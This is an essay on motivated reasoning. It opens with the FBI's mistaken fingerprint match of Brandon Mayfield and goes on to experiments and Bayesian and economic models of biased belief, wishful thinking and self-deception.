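On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators in a van near one of the stations and sent images of the prints to other countries. The FBI matched one print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and arrested him in May. He spent two weeks in jail before the FBI learned that Spanish police had matched the print to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The Justice Department's inspector general reported on the mistake in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

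The error began with a real resemblance. An FBI examiner, Terry Green, marked seven features of the print from the bag and searched databases containing the fingerprints of more than 47 million people. Mayfield's print was fourth on one list of 20 candidates. According to the inspector general's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, up to ten features of the bag print were in similar positions on both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's.

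A search this large is likely to find lookalikes. If one finger in 100 million resembles a print this closely by chance, we would expect a search of 47 million people, with 470 million fingers, to find four or five. Ken Smith, a fingerprint expert, told investigators that he had come across 25 to 30 mistaken identifications while serving on a certification board, and that all but one had involved a computer search.

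#### How the match changed the reading of the print

Once Green thought he had a match, he began to interpret unclear parts of the print from the bag as support for it. He listed 15 points of similarity with Mayfield's finger, but five of them did not match anything on Daoud's. Those five were blurred or ambiguous in the print from the bag, and Green had not marked any of them before he saw Mayfield's print.

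He also changed his reading of five of the seven features he had originally marked. Each was either a ridge ending, where a skin ridge stops, or a fork, where it splits in two.

| Feature | Before seeing Mayfield's print | After seeing it | Daoud's finger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point 4 | Fork | Ending | Fork |
| Point 5 | Fork | Ending | Ending |
| Point 12 | Fork | Ending | Fork |
| Point 13 | Ending | Fork | Ending |
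| Another ending | Original position | One ridge lower | Original position |

All five changes made the print look more like Mayfield's, but Green's first reading had been right in four of the five cases. He told investigators that he ignored his original markings when he compared prints. As a result, he never had to explain why he had changed his mind.

Green and his unit chief, Michael Wieners, also relied on tiny details such as pores and dots. They treated details that matched Mayfield as evidence and apparently ignored many that did not. Wieners considered one pair of dots very persuasive, though the dots appeared in a print made by rolling Mayfield's finger and not in a flat print of the same finger taken the same day.

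Most obviously, the upper left part of the print did not match Mayfield at all. Under the FBI's own rules, a single difference that an examiner cannot explain rules out an identification. Green decided that this part came from a separate touch, perhaps by someone else. But the ridges continued smoothly from this part into the rest of the print, and the pressure looked the same in both.

The examiners also had explanations for other differences. The Office of the Inspector General found many of these explanations plausible individually, but found that there were too many of them. For example, if an identification depends on five independent explanations, each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all five are correct is about one in three.

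#### How the FBI responded to Spanish doubts

On 13 April, Spanish police reported that their comparison with Mayfield's prints was negative. Green and Wieners looked at the print again but did not find out why the Spanish examiners disagreed. The inspector general's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* records that two days later, the FBI laboratory said it was "absolutely confident" in the match. Other officials pressed for a meeting, and Wieners flew to Madrid. He told investigators that he had gone to explain the FBI's position and had not expected the Spanish to give a presentation.

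Wieners left the meeting expecting the Spanish examiners to change their minds. Two Spanish officials there said that they had agreed only to look again. In May, the Spanish police asked for more of Mayfield's fingerprints. A Justice Department lawyer reported in an email that the FBI's representative in Madrid thought the Spanish police had probably realised their mistake and wanted to "save face". But the Spanish examiners had already found differences that they could not reconcile with a match. Their laboratory director said he had told the FBI representative this, but the representative denied it.

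Meanwhile, FBI agents in Oregon looked for other evidence against Mayfield. They found no sign that he had recently been abroad, and his passport had expired. They considered whether he had travelled under a false name, or had touched the bag in the United States before someone took it to Spain. One agent remarked that Mayfield was "one cool customer" if he was guilty.

These theories made some sense if the fingerprint was certainly his. Suppose investigators were 20 times as likely to find no other link to the bombing if the identification was wrong as if it was right. Someone who started with odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of the identification should still have favoured it by 500 to 1. Someone who started at 10 to 1 should have ended at 1 to 2 and concluded that the identification was probably wrong. The agents may therefore have reasoned fairly well from the laboratory's excessive confidence.

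On 19 May, Spanish police told the FBI about Daoud. Wieners said his "heart sank" when he saw that Daoud's finger matched the upper left part of the print. He soon believed the print was Daoud's, but he kept this to himself because he did not trust his own objectivity. Green still thought it was Mayfield's. The FBI withdrew its identification of Mayfield on 24 May but did not formally identify Daoud as the source until later.

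### What part did desire play?

Desire explains little about how the mistake began. When Green made the identification, he knew only Mayfield's FBI number and which finger the print came from, so he had no personal reason to want the match to be Mayfield. He may have wanted to help solve the crime, but any match would have done that, and he had searched at least seven other prints from the case without declaring a match. The Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence to conclude that the pressure of a terrorism case caused the error. The resemblance between the prints better explains Green's initial belief, which then affected how he read the unclear details.

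Desire may have mattered more once the FBI had committed itself to the identification. One colleague said Green was proud of it, and the laboratory had a reputation to protect. But the inspector general blamed overconfidence in the examiners' skill, which could have led them to dismiss the Spanish report even if they had no wish to be right. The evidence is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

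An outside expert, Kenneth Moses, also wrongly concluded that the print was Mayfield's, and explained away the upper left part in much the same way. This too suggests that the error did not require a wish to protect the FBI. Mayfield's own lawyers had chosen Moses from a list of names the FBI laboratory had recommended, so any bias toward the side that hired him would have favoured Mayfield. He knew the FBI's conclusion, which may have influenced him, but he did not share its stake in the original decision.

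The inspector general concluded that what the examiners learned about Mayfield himself probably contributed to their failure to reconsider the mistaken identification, but was not the main cause. They did not know he was Muslim when they made the identification. They later learned this, and also that in a child custody dispute he had represented a man convicted of a terrorism offence. Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the match had been to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising.

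Lack of time may have played a small part. Two other FBI examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but both said they did not have time for a full comparison. One thought he might have mentioned his concerns in passing.

The laboratory's procedures also made disagreement difficult. The examiner who officially verified the match knew that Green had already made it. If he had disagreed, a supervisor would have had to settle the dispute and might have had to decide that a colleague was wrong. Wieners had not had to settle one since becoming a unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The verifier refused to be interviewed, and the Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence that the procedure had influenced him. It still recommended changes, including verification by examiners who do not know the first result.

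### Tunnel vision in other investigations

Findley and Scott (2006) argue in *The Multiple Dimensions of Tunnel Vision in Criminal Cases* that tunnel vision is a wider problem in criminal justice, and that some rules and policies demand or teach it. For example, some interrogation training teaches police to question a suspect as if they already know he is guilty. An officer who follows this training may ignore signs of innocence without personally wanting the suspect convicted.

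Experiments suggest that an early belief can distort later judgements. In a 2009 study by Barbara O'Brien, people who had to name their main suspect partway through reading a mock police file later showed more bias towards that person's guilt than people who had not named anyone. Most real investigators have more training than these participants, but experience does not remove the problem. Karl Ask and his colleagues found that Swedish police trainees judged evidence less reliable when it contradicted their belief that a suspect was guilty. The difference was larger for witness statements than for DNA, which leaves less room for interpretation.

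In 2006, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron used the Mayfield case to test five experienced fingerprint examiners. Each examiner received a pair of prints that they had judged a match years earlier, but the researchers told them it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Four of the five changed their minds. Three decided that the prints did not match, and one decided that there was not enough information to tell. They had no obvious reason to want the prints to differ, so what they had heard about the case probably influenced them.

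Five people are too few to show how common such changes are, and a larger study found a different pattern. In 2009, Glenn Langenburg and colleagues gave fingerprint specialists another examiner's conclusions before the specialists compared the prints themselves. These specialists were more cautious and made fewer wrong judgements than a group given no such information. People without training were more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. Information about a case can therefore influence experts without always leading them to the answer it suggests.

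## Could reasoning that looks biased be rational?

Much of the evidence for motivated reasoning is that people with different opinions judge the same evidence differently. Some of them may be reasoning well. A person with good grounds for a belief should be hard to persuade that it is false, and may reasonably doubt a study that contradicts it.

### The death penalty experiment

The classic case is an experiment that Lord, Ross and Lepper reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm opinions on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The students first saw only the results, then read about the methods, some criticisms and the researchers' replies. They gave all their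 answers on scales from −8 to 8.

| | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well conducted: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well conducted: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 |

Each group preferred the study that agreed with it, a pattern Lord and colleagues called biased assimilation. Both groups also said the mixed evidence had strengthened their views, an effect called attitude polarisation. After seeing only the results, both groups reported moving towards each study's finding, but further towards the one they agreed with, for a net change of +0.6 among supporters and −0.5 among opponents. After reading the details, both groups said that even the study they disagreed with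 had strengthened their views, and the net changes grew to those in the table.

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment online with 118 people and got very similar results. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence as better conducted by 3.2 points, and opponents rated the other study as better conducted by 2.8. Both groups again said their views had become stronger.

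However, the finding about polarisation relies on people's own reports of how their views changed, and someone who has just read an annoying study may say it strengthened her opinion when it did not. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people judged essays, and polarisation in the changes of opinion they reported on capital punishment. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that instead measured attitudes before and after has found polarisation. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that some people move from a moderate view to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence, but that this is uncommon.

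The 1979 experiment also lacked a control group, because every student read both studies. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned other participants different combinations of studies, such as two on the same side, and found that people generally changed their beliefs in the direction of the evidence, even when it was unwelcome. Each study that found a deterrent effect raised liberals' belief in deterrence by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and each study that found none lowered conservatives' belief by about 0.5 points.

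Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that this is the normal pattern. In one of his experiments, an article by Senator Rand Paul calling for a flat tax moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the idea by half a point to a full point on a seven-point scale. Coppock points out that people can dislike an argument, and think less of the person who made it, and still be slightly persuaded.

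Biased assimilation has therefore held up much better than polarisation. But people who rate the two studies differently may not be making a mistake.

### Different starting points

Suppose a commentator says that the death penalty does not deter murder. He is equally likely to be an expert who is always right or a fraud who flips a coin. One listener puts the probability that the death penalty deters murder at 0.8, and another puts it at 0.2.

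If the death penalty does deter murder, only a fraud would deny it, and he would do so half the time, so the chance of a denial is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it does not deter murder, an expert would always deny it and a fraud would do so half the time, so the chance is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The likelihood ratio is therefore one third, and both listeners should divide their odds on deterrence by three. The first listener's odds fall from 4:1 to 4:3, a probability of 0.57, and the second's fall from 1:4 to 1:12, a probability of 0.08.

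They should also change their opinions of the commentator. Before he spoke, the first listener put the chance that he was an expert who would deny deterrence at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the chance that he was a fraud who would deny it at 0.25. She should now put the probability that he is an expert at 0.1 / 0.35 = 0.29. For the second listener, the same calculation gives 0.4 / 0.65 = 0.62.

Now suppose a second commentator, also equally likely to be an expert or a fraud, says that the death penalty does deter murder.

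| | Listener who started at 0.8 | Listener who started at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence, after the denial | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| First commentator is an expert, after the denial | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Deterrence, after hearing both | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| First commentator is an expert, after hearing both | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Second commentator is an expert, after hearing both | 0.53 | 0.13 |

The listeners end up with the beliefs they started with and disagree sharply about whom to trust. Neither has a motive, but their ratings of the commentators look like biased assimilation.

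Even under this defence, the first listener should lower her probability of deterrence to 0.57 after the denial, though she is right to think that the commentator is probably a fraud. Staying at 0.8 because she no longer trusts him would be a mistake, since the 0.57 already takes into account the chance that he is a fraud.

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, call the difficulty of telling these explanations apart the "observational equivalence problem". They discuss an experiment in which a message about the scientific consensus on climate change persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not more knowledgeable Republicans. The more knowledgeable Republicans may have been protecting an opinion, or they may have wanted the truth but distrusted climate scientists. Better evidence from a source they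 trust should help persuade them if distrust was the reason, but might not if they were protecting an opinion.

Even people whose beliefs shift away from a message could be reasoning well. If a listener thinks a politician is wrong more often than right on some subject, she should become less confident in whatever he says about it.

In 2020, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand criticised the usual experiments on political bias for a similar reason. Researchers can randomly assign what someone reads, but not which party she supports, and supporters of different parties start out with different beliefs. If they disagree about a study, the cause could be party loyalty or those earlier beliefs.

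None of this shows that the participants were rational. A man might come to distrust climate scientists because he dislikes their conclusions. His later judgements could still follow Bayes' rule perfectly, so an experiment that began after he lost trust would not detect the bias.

### Is it reasonable to look harder at unwelcome evidence?

People also tend to examine unwelcome evidence more closely, as the saliva test showed. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that this can lead to reasonable beliefs. He contrasts it with a kind of dogmatism that Saul Kripke described, in which a person reasons that if her belief is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, so she can ignore it.

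The mistake, as Gilbert Harman explained, is that the new evidence may remove her justification for the belief, and with it her reason for calling the evidence misleading. Dogmatism also makes her opinions depend on the order in which she gets evidence. If two equally reliable experts disagree, she will believe whichever one she happens to consult first.

Kelly illustrates the difference with Cebes, who doubts that people have immortal souls and hears Socrates argue that they do. In one version, Cebes decides the argument must be flawed because its conclusion is false. In the other, his doubt makes him study the argument carefully until he finds a word whose meaning changes halfway through. He would have missed this if he had agreed with the conclusion, but the flaw is real and gives him a good reason to reject the argument.

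If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, a believer in deterrence may accept that the death penalty is the reason, while a sceptic looks for another. If the sceptic finds a plausible one, she should treat the figures as weaker evidence for deterrence than the believer does, because she knows of an alternative that the believer has not considered.

Kelly extends this to desires. The philosopher Robert Nozick openly wanted to find flaws in arguments that people lack free will. Any real flaw he found would still be a flaw, although his desire to find it might lead him to exaggerate its importance.

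#### Allowing for a one-sided search

A person who checks only unwelcome studies should remember that she has not checked the welcome ones. Suppose half of all studies have a fatal flaw that makes their results no better than a coin flip, and anyone who looks for the flaw will find it. Suppose also that a sound study is three times as likely to support a claim when the claim is true as when it is false, and three times as likely to oppose the claim when it is false as when it is true. An unchecked study might be flawed, so its likelihood ratio is only 0.625 / 0.375, or about 1.67, rather than 3.

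A woman who starts at even odds reads one study on each side and checks only the unwelcome one.

| What she finds in the unwelcome study | If she allows for possible flaws in the welcome study | If she assumes the welcome study is sound |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| No flaw | 0.36 | 0.50 |

If she allows for possible flaws in the welcome study, her belief can go up or down, and on average it stays at 0.50. If she assumes the study is sound, her belief either rises or stays where it was, so over many pairs of studies she will become more convinced whether or not the claim is true.

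Kelly accepts a version of this point. As Dorst (2023) explains in *Rational Polarization*, Kelly thinks selective scrutiny can justify polarisation only in people who don't realise they are being selective. Anyone who does realise it should expect to find more flaws on the side she checks, and should lower her confidence when she finds none.

*Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) also objects that close scrutiny of unwelcome evidence is reasonable only if the person's state of mind would let her judge that evidence generously. If it would not, her scrutiny is irrational for the same reasons as dogmatism. This seems right, because the second Cebes was reasonable in that he found a real flaw, and someone determined to find one may settle for something much weaker.

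#### Dorst's defence of predictable polarisation

Dorst argues that people can rationally polarise even when they know they are being selective. Standard Bayesian models rule this out. If a person can foresee that new evidence will make her more confident on average, those models require her to be more confident already. Dorst rejects the models' assumption that a rational person is always sure how to respond to her evidence.

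One of his examples is a word puzzle in which a person sees some letters with gaps and judges whether they can form a word. Suppose half the puzzles have a solution and she finds it in half of those. When she finds a word, she is certain. When she doesn't, a standard Bayesian would put the chance of a solution at one in three. Her average probability across all the puzzles would be 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3, which is still one half.

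Dorst thinks a failed search leaves her unsure what to believe. If she has missed a word, the letters may give her some reason to suspect it, though she cannot tell how much weight to give that suspicion. Suppose her probability that there is a word should be two in three when she has missed one, and one in three when there is none. Her average probability after searching is then 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3, or about 0.58. She can expect to become more confident that there is a word, although in Dorst's model she can also expect each search to make her more accurate.

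He argues that looking for flaws works in the same way, because a flaw is easy to recognise once found, while a failed search is hard to interpret. Since people are better at finding flaws in arguments they disagree with, it makes sense for them to search those arguments. Over many searches, they will tend to become more confident in what they already believed.

An obvious objection is that anyone who can foresee this should correct for it. Dorst imagines Haley, who works through a long series of puzzles, each of which can be solved only if a particular coin landed heads. As she predicted at the start, she ends up confident that more than half the coins landed heads. Thomas, whose puzzles can be solved only if the coins landed tails, becomes confident of the opposite. Dorst replies that Haley doesn't know which of her judgements are too high, and that she should expect lowering her confidence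 about any particular coin to make her less accurate.

Dorst's argument for such strong polarisation relies on Haley forgetting the individual puzzles and keeping only her conclusions. He also makes a major concession, that someone choosing a policy for her whole life would expect to be more accurate if she examined both sides evenly. Anyone who understands this has a good reason to adopt that policy. Dorst shows how each step towards polarisation might be reasonable, but this gives Haley little reason to trust the beliefs she ends up with.

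### News that reveals nothing about its source

Neither Kelly nor Dorst defends someone who gives an argument less weight simply because she dislikes its conclusion. To test whether people do this, experimenters have to remove the effect of their prior beliefs. In the earlier example, a listener who gave deterrence a probability of exactly 0.5 would learn nothing about whether the commentator was an expert, whatever he said.

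In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) put participants in that position on political questions, using the method from his study of leukaemia survival. For one question, he told them that the United States had 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the figure in 2016. After answering, participants judged how much to trust a message saying that the true figure was higher or lower.

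A Republican might guess 70 and a Democrat 50, but each has said the true figure is equally likely to be above or below their own guess, so neither should trust the message "higher" more than "lower". Participants had a reason to answer honestly because accurate estimates improved their chances of winning $10.

In a study of 987 people, Thaler found that those who preferred one party trusted news that suited their party about 9 percentage points more than news that did not. The difference was statistically significant for eight of the nine political topics, which included climate change, gun laws and racial discrimination. Trust in news on neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. The gap was larger among stronger partisans, and the same pattern appeared with new participants a year later.

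Participants also trusted false messages about political topics 6 points more than true ones. Their guesses tended to err in their party's favor, so the true message was often the unwelcome one.

This is strong evidence that people's politics can bias their judgement in a way that differing priors do not explain. But the method depends on participants reporting their guesses accurately. A Republican who thought murders had probably risen sharply, but gave a cautious figure, would have good reason to believe a message that the true figure was higher. Thaler checked for such misreporting and concluded it was unlikely to explain the results.

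### Changing the order of information

*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) tests for motivated reasoning with ordinary political arguments, since political news rarely comes as a message about one's own guess. Bayesian updating gives the same final answer whatever order the evidence comes in, just as 2 × 3 equals 3 × 2. But the order will matter if learning one fact gives people a motive to misjudge the next.

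#### Party endorsements

In their first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six real ballot proposals, such as a plan to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Politicians from both parties had taken each side of every proposal, so the researchers could truthfully show some participants two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, and show others the reverse. Participants also read an argument for or against the proposal, either before or after seeing the politicians' positions.

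Participants showed several of the usual signs of bias. They rated arguments that agreed with their initial view as about 10 points more persuasive out of 100. Their support for a proposal was about 12 points higher when their own party's politicians backed it than when the other party's did. Reading a favourable argument instead of an unfavourable one changed support by only about 5 points.

But the order made no clear difference. If people had dismissed arguments against their party's position, endorsements should have had more effect when they came before the arguments. They had 0.8 points less effect, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the results ruled out an increase of more than about one point. Participants also showed no clear tendency to remember arguments better when they already knew that the arguments suited their party.

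The participants may have treated the endorsements as useful information. A voter who usually agrees with her party can reasonably take its support as a sign that she would like a proposal. Some people may also have guessed their party's position before seeing it, which would have given them the same motive in either order. Democrats who liked a proposal expected the share of Democrats among its endorsers to be about 20 percentage points higher than Democrats who disliked it did.

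#### Arguing for an assigned side

The second study also had 1,500 participants and used three of the same proposals, but it left out the endorsements. Participants read four short pieces of information about each proposal and wrote an argument for or against it. The researchers assigned the sides at random and offered a bonus for persuasive writing. Some participants learned their side before reading the information and others afterwards.

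People who argued for a proposal ended up more likely to say they would vote for it than people who argued against it. The gap was about 7 points among those who learned their side late and nearly 12 points among those who learned it early. Earlier bargaining experiments had found a similar effect of learning one's side early.

The 7-point gap has an innocent explanation, since people may be persuaded by arguments they have just written. The larger gap is harder to explain this way, because both groups saw the same kinds of information and wrote the same kinds of arguments. Little and Nunnari think that people who knew their side while reading paid more attention to facts that would help them. As they read, those preparing to argue in favour became more supportive than those preparing to argue against, which accounted for about half of the extra gap. People were also more likely to use a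 helpful fact if they had known it was helpful when they first read it.

Those two analyses are weaker evidence than the main result because Little and Nunnari had not planned them. In a planned test, people who knew their side remembered slightly more of the facts that supported it, but the effect was not statistically significant. The early group also had two chances to move towards their side, when they learned it and when they wrote the argument, which may explain some of the difference.

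Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may cause more motivated reasoning than party loyalty does. They suspect that politicians and activists, who spend much of their time arguing, could be more prone to it than ordinary voters.

Their results do not contradict Thaler's. They had to choose proposals that divided both parties, whereas he asked about some of the most partisan questions in American politics. People may have cared much less about whether their party was right about ranked-choice voting than about whether crime had risen under Obama.

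### When the evidence is clear

Two studies from 2026 suggest that political bias is weaker when the facts are easier to judge. In *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, Onishi (2026) studied Partygate, the British scandal over gatherings in government buildings during COVID-19 restrictions. An incriminating video came out unexpectedly while a national survey was under way. After its release, even supporters of the governing party judged the government's handling of the pandemic less favourably, liked the party less and were less likely to say they would vote for it. Opposition supporters hardly changed their views, probably because they already had a low opinion of the government.

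This suggests that party loyalty has limits, but people with no motive would also respond more to clear evidence. If both listeners in the earlier example had been 99 per cent sure that the commentator was an expert, even the one who started at 0.8 should have dropped to 0.02 after hearing his denial.

*Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) reports more motivated reasoning about complex topics than about simple ones, and less among people who trust institutions more. The finding about trust faces the same objection as much of the earlier research, because someone who distrusts the institution that published a figure has a reason to doubt it, whatever she wants to be true.

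## Why would an agent have beliefs that bend to its desires?

Biased beliefs can harm the people who hold them. Participants in Engelmann's experiments lost money by misreading the striped patches, and a person who refuses to believe that she is ill may miss her chance of treatment. People may hold such beliefs because pleasant beliefs are worth having for their own sake, or because biased beliefs help them persuade others. The beliefs may also bring no benefit and be a side effect of the way minds pursue goals.

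### Beliefs that are worth having in themselves

A woman who expects a promotion enjoys the months before the decision, whether or not she gets it. Economists call this belief-based utility, meaning the satisfaction or distress that comes from holding a belief, apart from any action it leads to.

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model (*Optimal Expectations*, 2005), optimism makes a person happier now, because she looks forward to a better future, but leads her to make worse decisions. She ends up with the beliefs that give her the most happiness on average over her life, counting both what she looks forward to and what actually happens.

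The model implies that a little optimism nearly always leaves a person better off, because a small departure from the best decision does almost no harm, while even slight optimism gives some pleasure. Suppose that when the woman overestimates her chance of promotion by *x* percentage points, she gains *x* units of pleasure and loses *x*²/20 units through bad decisions. With an error of 1 point, she gains 1 unit and loses only 0.05. The best error is 10 points, where she gains 10 units and loses 5. At 20 points, she loses as much as she gains. If bad decisions did twice as much harm, the best error would fall to 5 points, so the model predicts less bias where mistakes are more harmful.

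The model can also explain why people who dislike risk still buy lottery tickets. A ticket is a poor investment, but it lets the buyer dream about winning a huge prize. She has to buy one to have this dream, because people in the model cannot believe in something they know to be impossible.

One difficulty is that the model uses the true odds to work out which false belief is best, so some part of the person must know them. Brunnermeier and Parker reply that the process is unconscious. They suggest that people approach a problem optimistically and then think harder if a lot is at stake. They also think more realistic competitors need not drive such optimists to extinction, since a bias that shrinks when mistakes would do more harm is hard to exploit, some environments reward risk-taking, and happier people tend to be healthier.

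A more serious problem is that, in Brunnermeier and Parker's model, only the harm from bad decisions limits these beliefs. A football supporter who has no money on a match and no decision to make about it would therefore be certain that her team will win. Brunnermeier and Parker accept that there may be other limits on how far beliefs can depart from reality.

### A cost for departing from the evidence

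Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, propose such a limit. In their model, a person pays a cost for believing something that differs from what the evidence supports, and the cost grows with the difference. She chooses the belief that maximises:

expected pleasure from the belief − *d* × distance of the belief from the evidence

The distance is a standard statistical measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and *d* sets how costly it is to depart from the evidence. If *q* is the probability of an outcome according to the evidence and *u* is its utility, the probability *p* that she ends up believing is:

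*p* is proportional to *q* × exp(*u*/*d*)

When there are only two outcomes, she therefore multiplies the odds of the better one by exp(utility gap / *d*). Suppose the evidence gives her a 0.3 probability of promotion, and being promoted is worth 1 unit more than not. If *d* is 1, she multiplies odds of 3 to 7 by 2.72 and believes her chance is 0.54. This gives her 0.54 units of expected pleasure minus a penalty of about 0.12, leaving 0.42. An accurate belief would leave her with 0.30, and certainty of success would leave her with −0.20.

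| Probability according to the evidence | Belief when *d* = 1 | Belief when *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The formula predicts the most bias when the outcome is uncertain and the person cares a lot about it. Someone who wants a promotion but has almost no chance of getting it still thinks it unlikely.

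Caplin and Leahy use the formula to explain procrastination. Suppose a chore takes 1 unit of effort today. If a man waits, it will take 0.5 units if he is free tomorrow and 2 if he is busy, and the two are equally likely. Waiting takes 1.25 units on average, so he should do the chore now. But with *d* at 1, he puts his chance of being free at 82 per cent and expects to need only 0.77 units if he waits. Adding the penalty for distorting his belief raises the total to 0.99, which is still below 1, so he puts the chore off.

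Mayraz (2013) uses the same formula in *Wishful Thinking* but does not think people choose their beliefs. He suggests that judgements of how desirable something is influence judgements of how likely it is, and that the strength of this influence varies between people. In some people the influence may be reversed, making them pessimists. This would fit Engelmann's finding that a few participants consistently saw danger more often than it was present.

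As Mayraz points out, the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with exp(utility gap / *d*) replacing the likelihood ratio. The woman who hopes for promotion treats her wish as if it were evidence 2.72 times as likely to appear if she is going to succeed than if she is not. She reasons as if the world had been arranged to suit her interests.

The formula depends on how one measures the distance between belief and evidence, and nobody has established which measure is right. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (Burgh and Melo, 2024) works out what happens with other measures. One of them leads to a formula that multiplies each probability by 1 + *g*/(2*d*), where *g* is the outcome's utility minus the average utility. With *d* at 1, the woman would put her chance of promotion at 0.41, compared with 0.54 under the exponential formula. With *d* at 0.15, she would rule out failure completely,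 although the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely. The exponential formula never reduces a positive probability to zero.

### What happens when accuracy pays more?

Brunnermeier and Parker's model and the exponential formula give different predictions for the effect of paying people to be right, and Mayraz designed an experiment to compare them. He showed 145 Oxford students charts of wheat prices, adapted from real share prices, and asked them to predict the price on a later date. "Farmers" earned more if the price turned out high, and "bakers" earned more if it turned out low. Both could also earn a bonus for accuracy. A cautious farmer had a reason to predict a low price, because she would then win the bonus if her wheat sold badly.

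Farmers nevertheless predicted higher prices than bakers did, £10,118 on average against £9,728. The difference was larger for charts that people found harder to predict, as both models imply. But if people balance the pleasure of a belief against the money they lose by being wrong, raising the maximum bonus from £1 to £5 should have cut the bias to about a fifth of its size. Mayraz found no reduction, and he could reject a fall to a fifth with a *p* value of about 0.01. Only 44 students were offered the £5 bonus, so he could have missed a smaller reduction.

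Higher rewards did not reduce wishful thinking about Engelmann's striped patches either, as the exponential formula predicts. A participant who faces a loss worth *L* if a pattern is dangerous will call it safe whenever the odds of safety, given the evidence, are greater than exp(−*L*/*d*). The bonus doesn't affect this threshold because it makes both answers more attractive in the same proportion. If *L*/*d* is 0.5, for example, she will say "safe" even when the evidence makes danger 60 per cent likely, however much she could earn for being right.

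Reward did reduce the bias among people who sometimes counted the coloured dots. The formula can accommodate this too, because counting improves the evidence. If counting lowers the evidence-based probability of safety from 0.3 to 0.01, the bias in the table shrinks from 24 percentage points to 2.

The formula is less successful at predicting how the size of the loss affects belief. If a threat of £0.10 turned an even chance of safety into 55 per cent, and if utility were proportional to money, a threat of £5 should have made people almost certain that they were safe. In Engelmann's experiment, the larger threat made little difference. A defender of the formula could say that the larger threat was nowhere near fifty times as unpleasant, and participants' anxiety did rise only modestly. It is harder to explain why people were biased about losses but not about equivalent gains, since the formula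 depends only on the gap in utility.

Barron's experiment with coloured balls poses another difficulty because people who could win £10 showed no bias. Caplin and Leahy would probably answer that *d* is very high when the odds are clear, as they suggest for a coin that everyone knows is fair. That is reasonable, but if *d* can vary with the situation, researchers need a way to measure it in advance. Otherwise they could explain any result by choosing a value of *d* afterwards to fit it.

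### Persuading other people

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. A liar may give herself away by looking nervous, but someone who believes what she says has no lie to hide. In 2011, Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel added that self-deceivers also avoid the effort of keeping a lie consistent, and that others punish them less if they turn out to be wrong.

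In a related theory proposed the same year, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that people evolved the ability to reason mainly so that they could argue with each other. If so, people should be quick to find arguments for their own side and uncritical of them, but good at judging arguments from others. In a 2016 study by Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues, participants explained their answers to reasoning problems and then assessed explanations that supposedly came from other people, one of which was their own. More than half of those who did not notice the trick rejected their own explanation.

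Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested Trivers's idea in 2019, in two experiments with 688 people in total. Participants did a difficult mental task, and half were then told that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before these meetings, everyone privately reported how well they thought they had done. Those who expected to try to persuade someone were significantly more overconfident than the rest. The researchers also gave participants feedback that was partly random, which made some more confident than others by chance. The extra confidence made them more persuasive.

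This is good evidence, because participants were randomly given a reason to persuade and their beliefs were private. It also shows that people become more confident when they have someone to convince and that this confidence helps them persuade, as the theory predicts. Schwardmann, van der Weele and Egon Tripodi later found that competitive debaters came to believe more in whichever side they had been assigned. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it remained when the researchers increased the pay for accuracy tenfold. Little and Nunnari's participants learned their side before reading the facts, and their beliefs shifted towards it in a similar way.

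The persuasion theory could also explain why Thaler found bias in beliefs about performance and politics but not about leukaemia survival. People often need to convince others that they are capable or that their party is right, but they rarely gain anything by convincing others that more children survive a disease.

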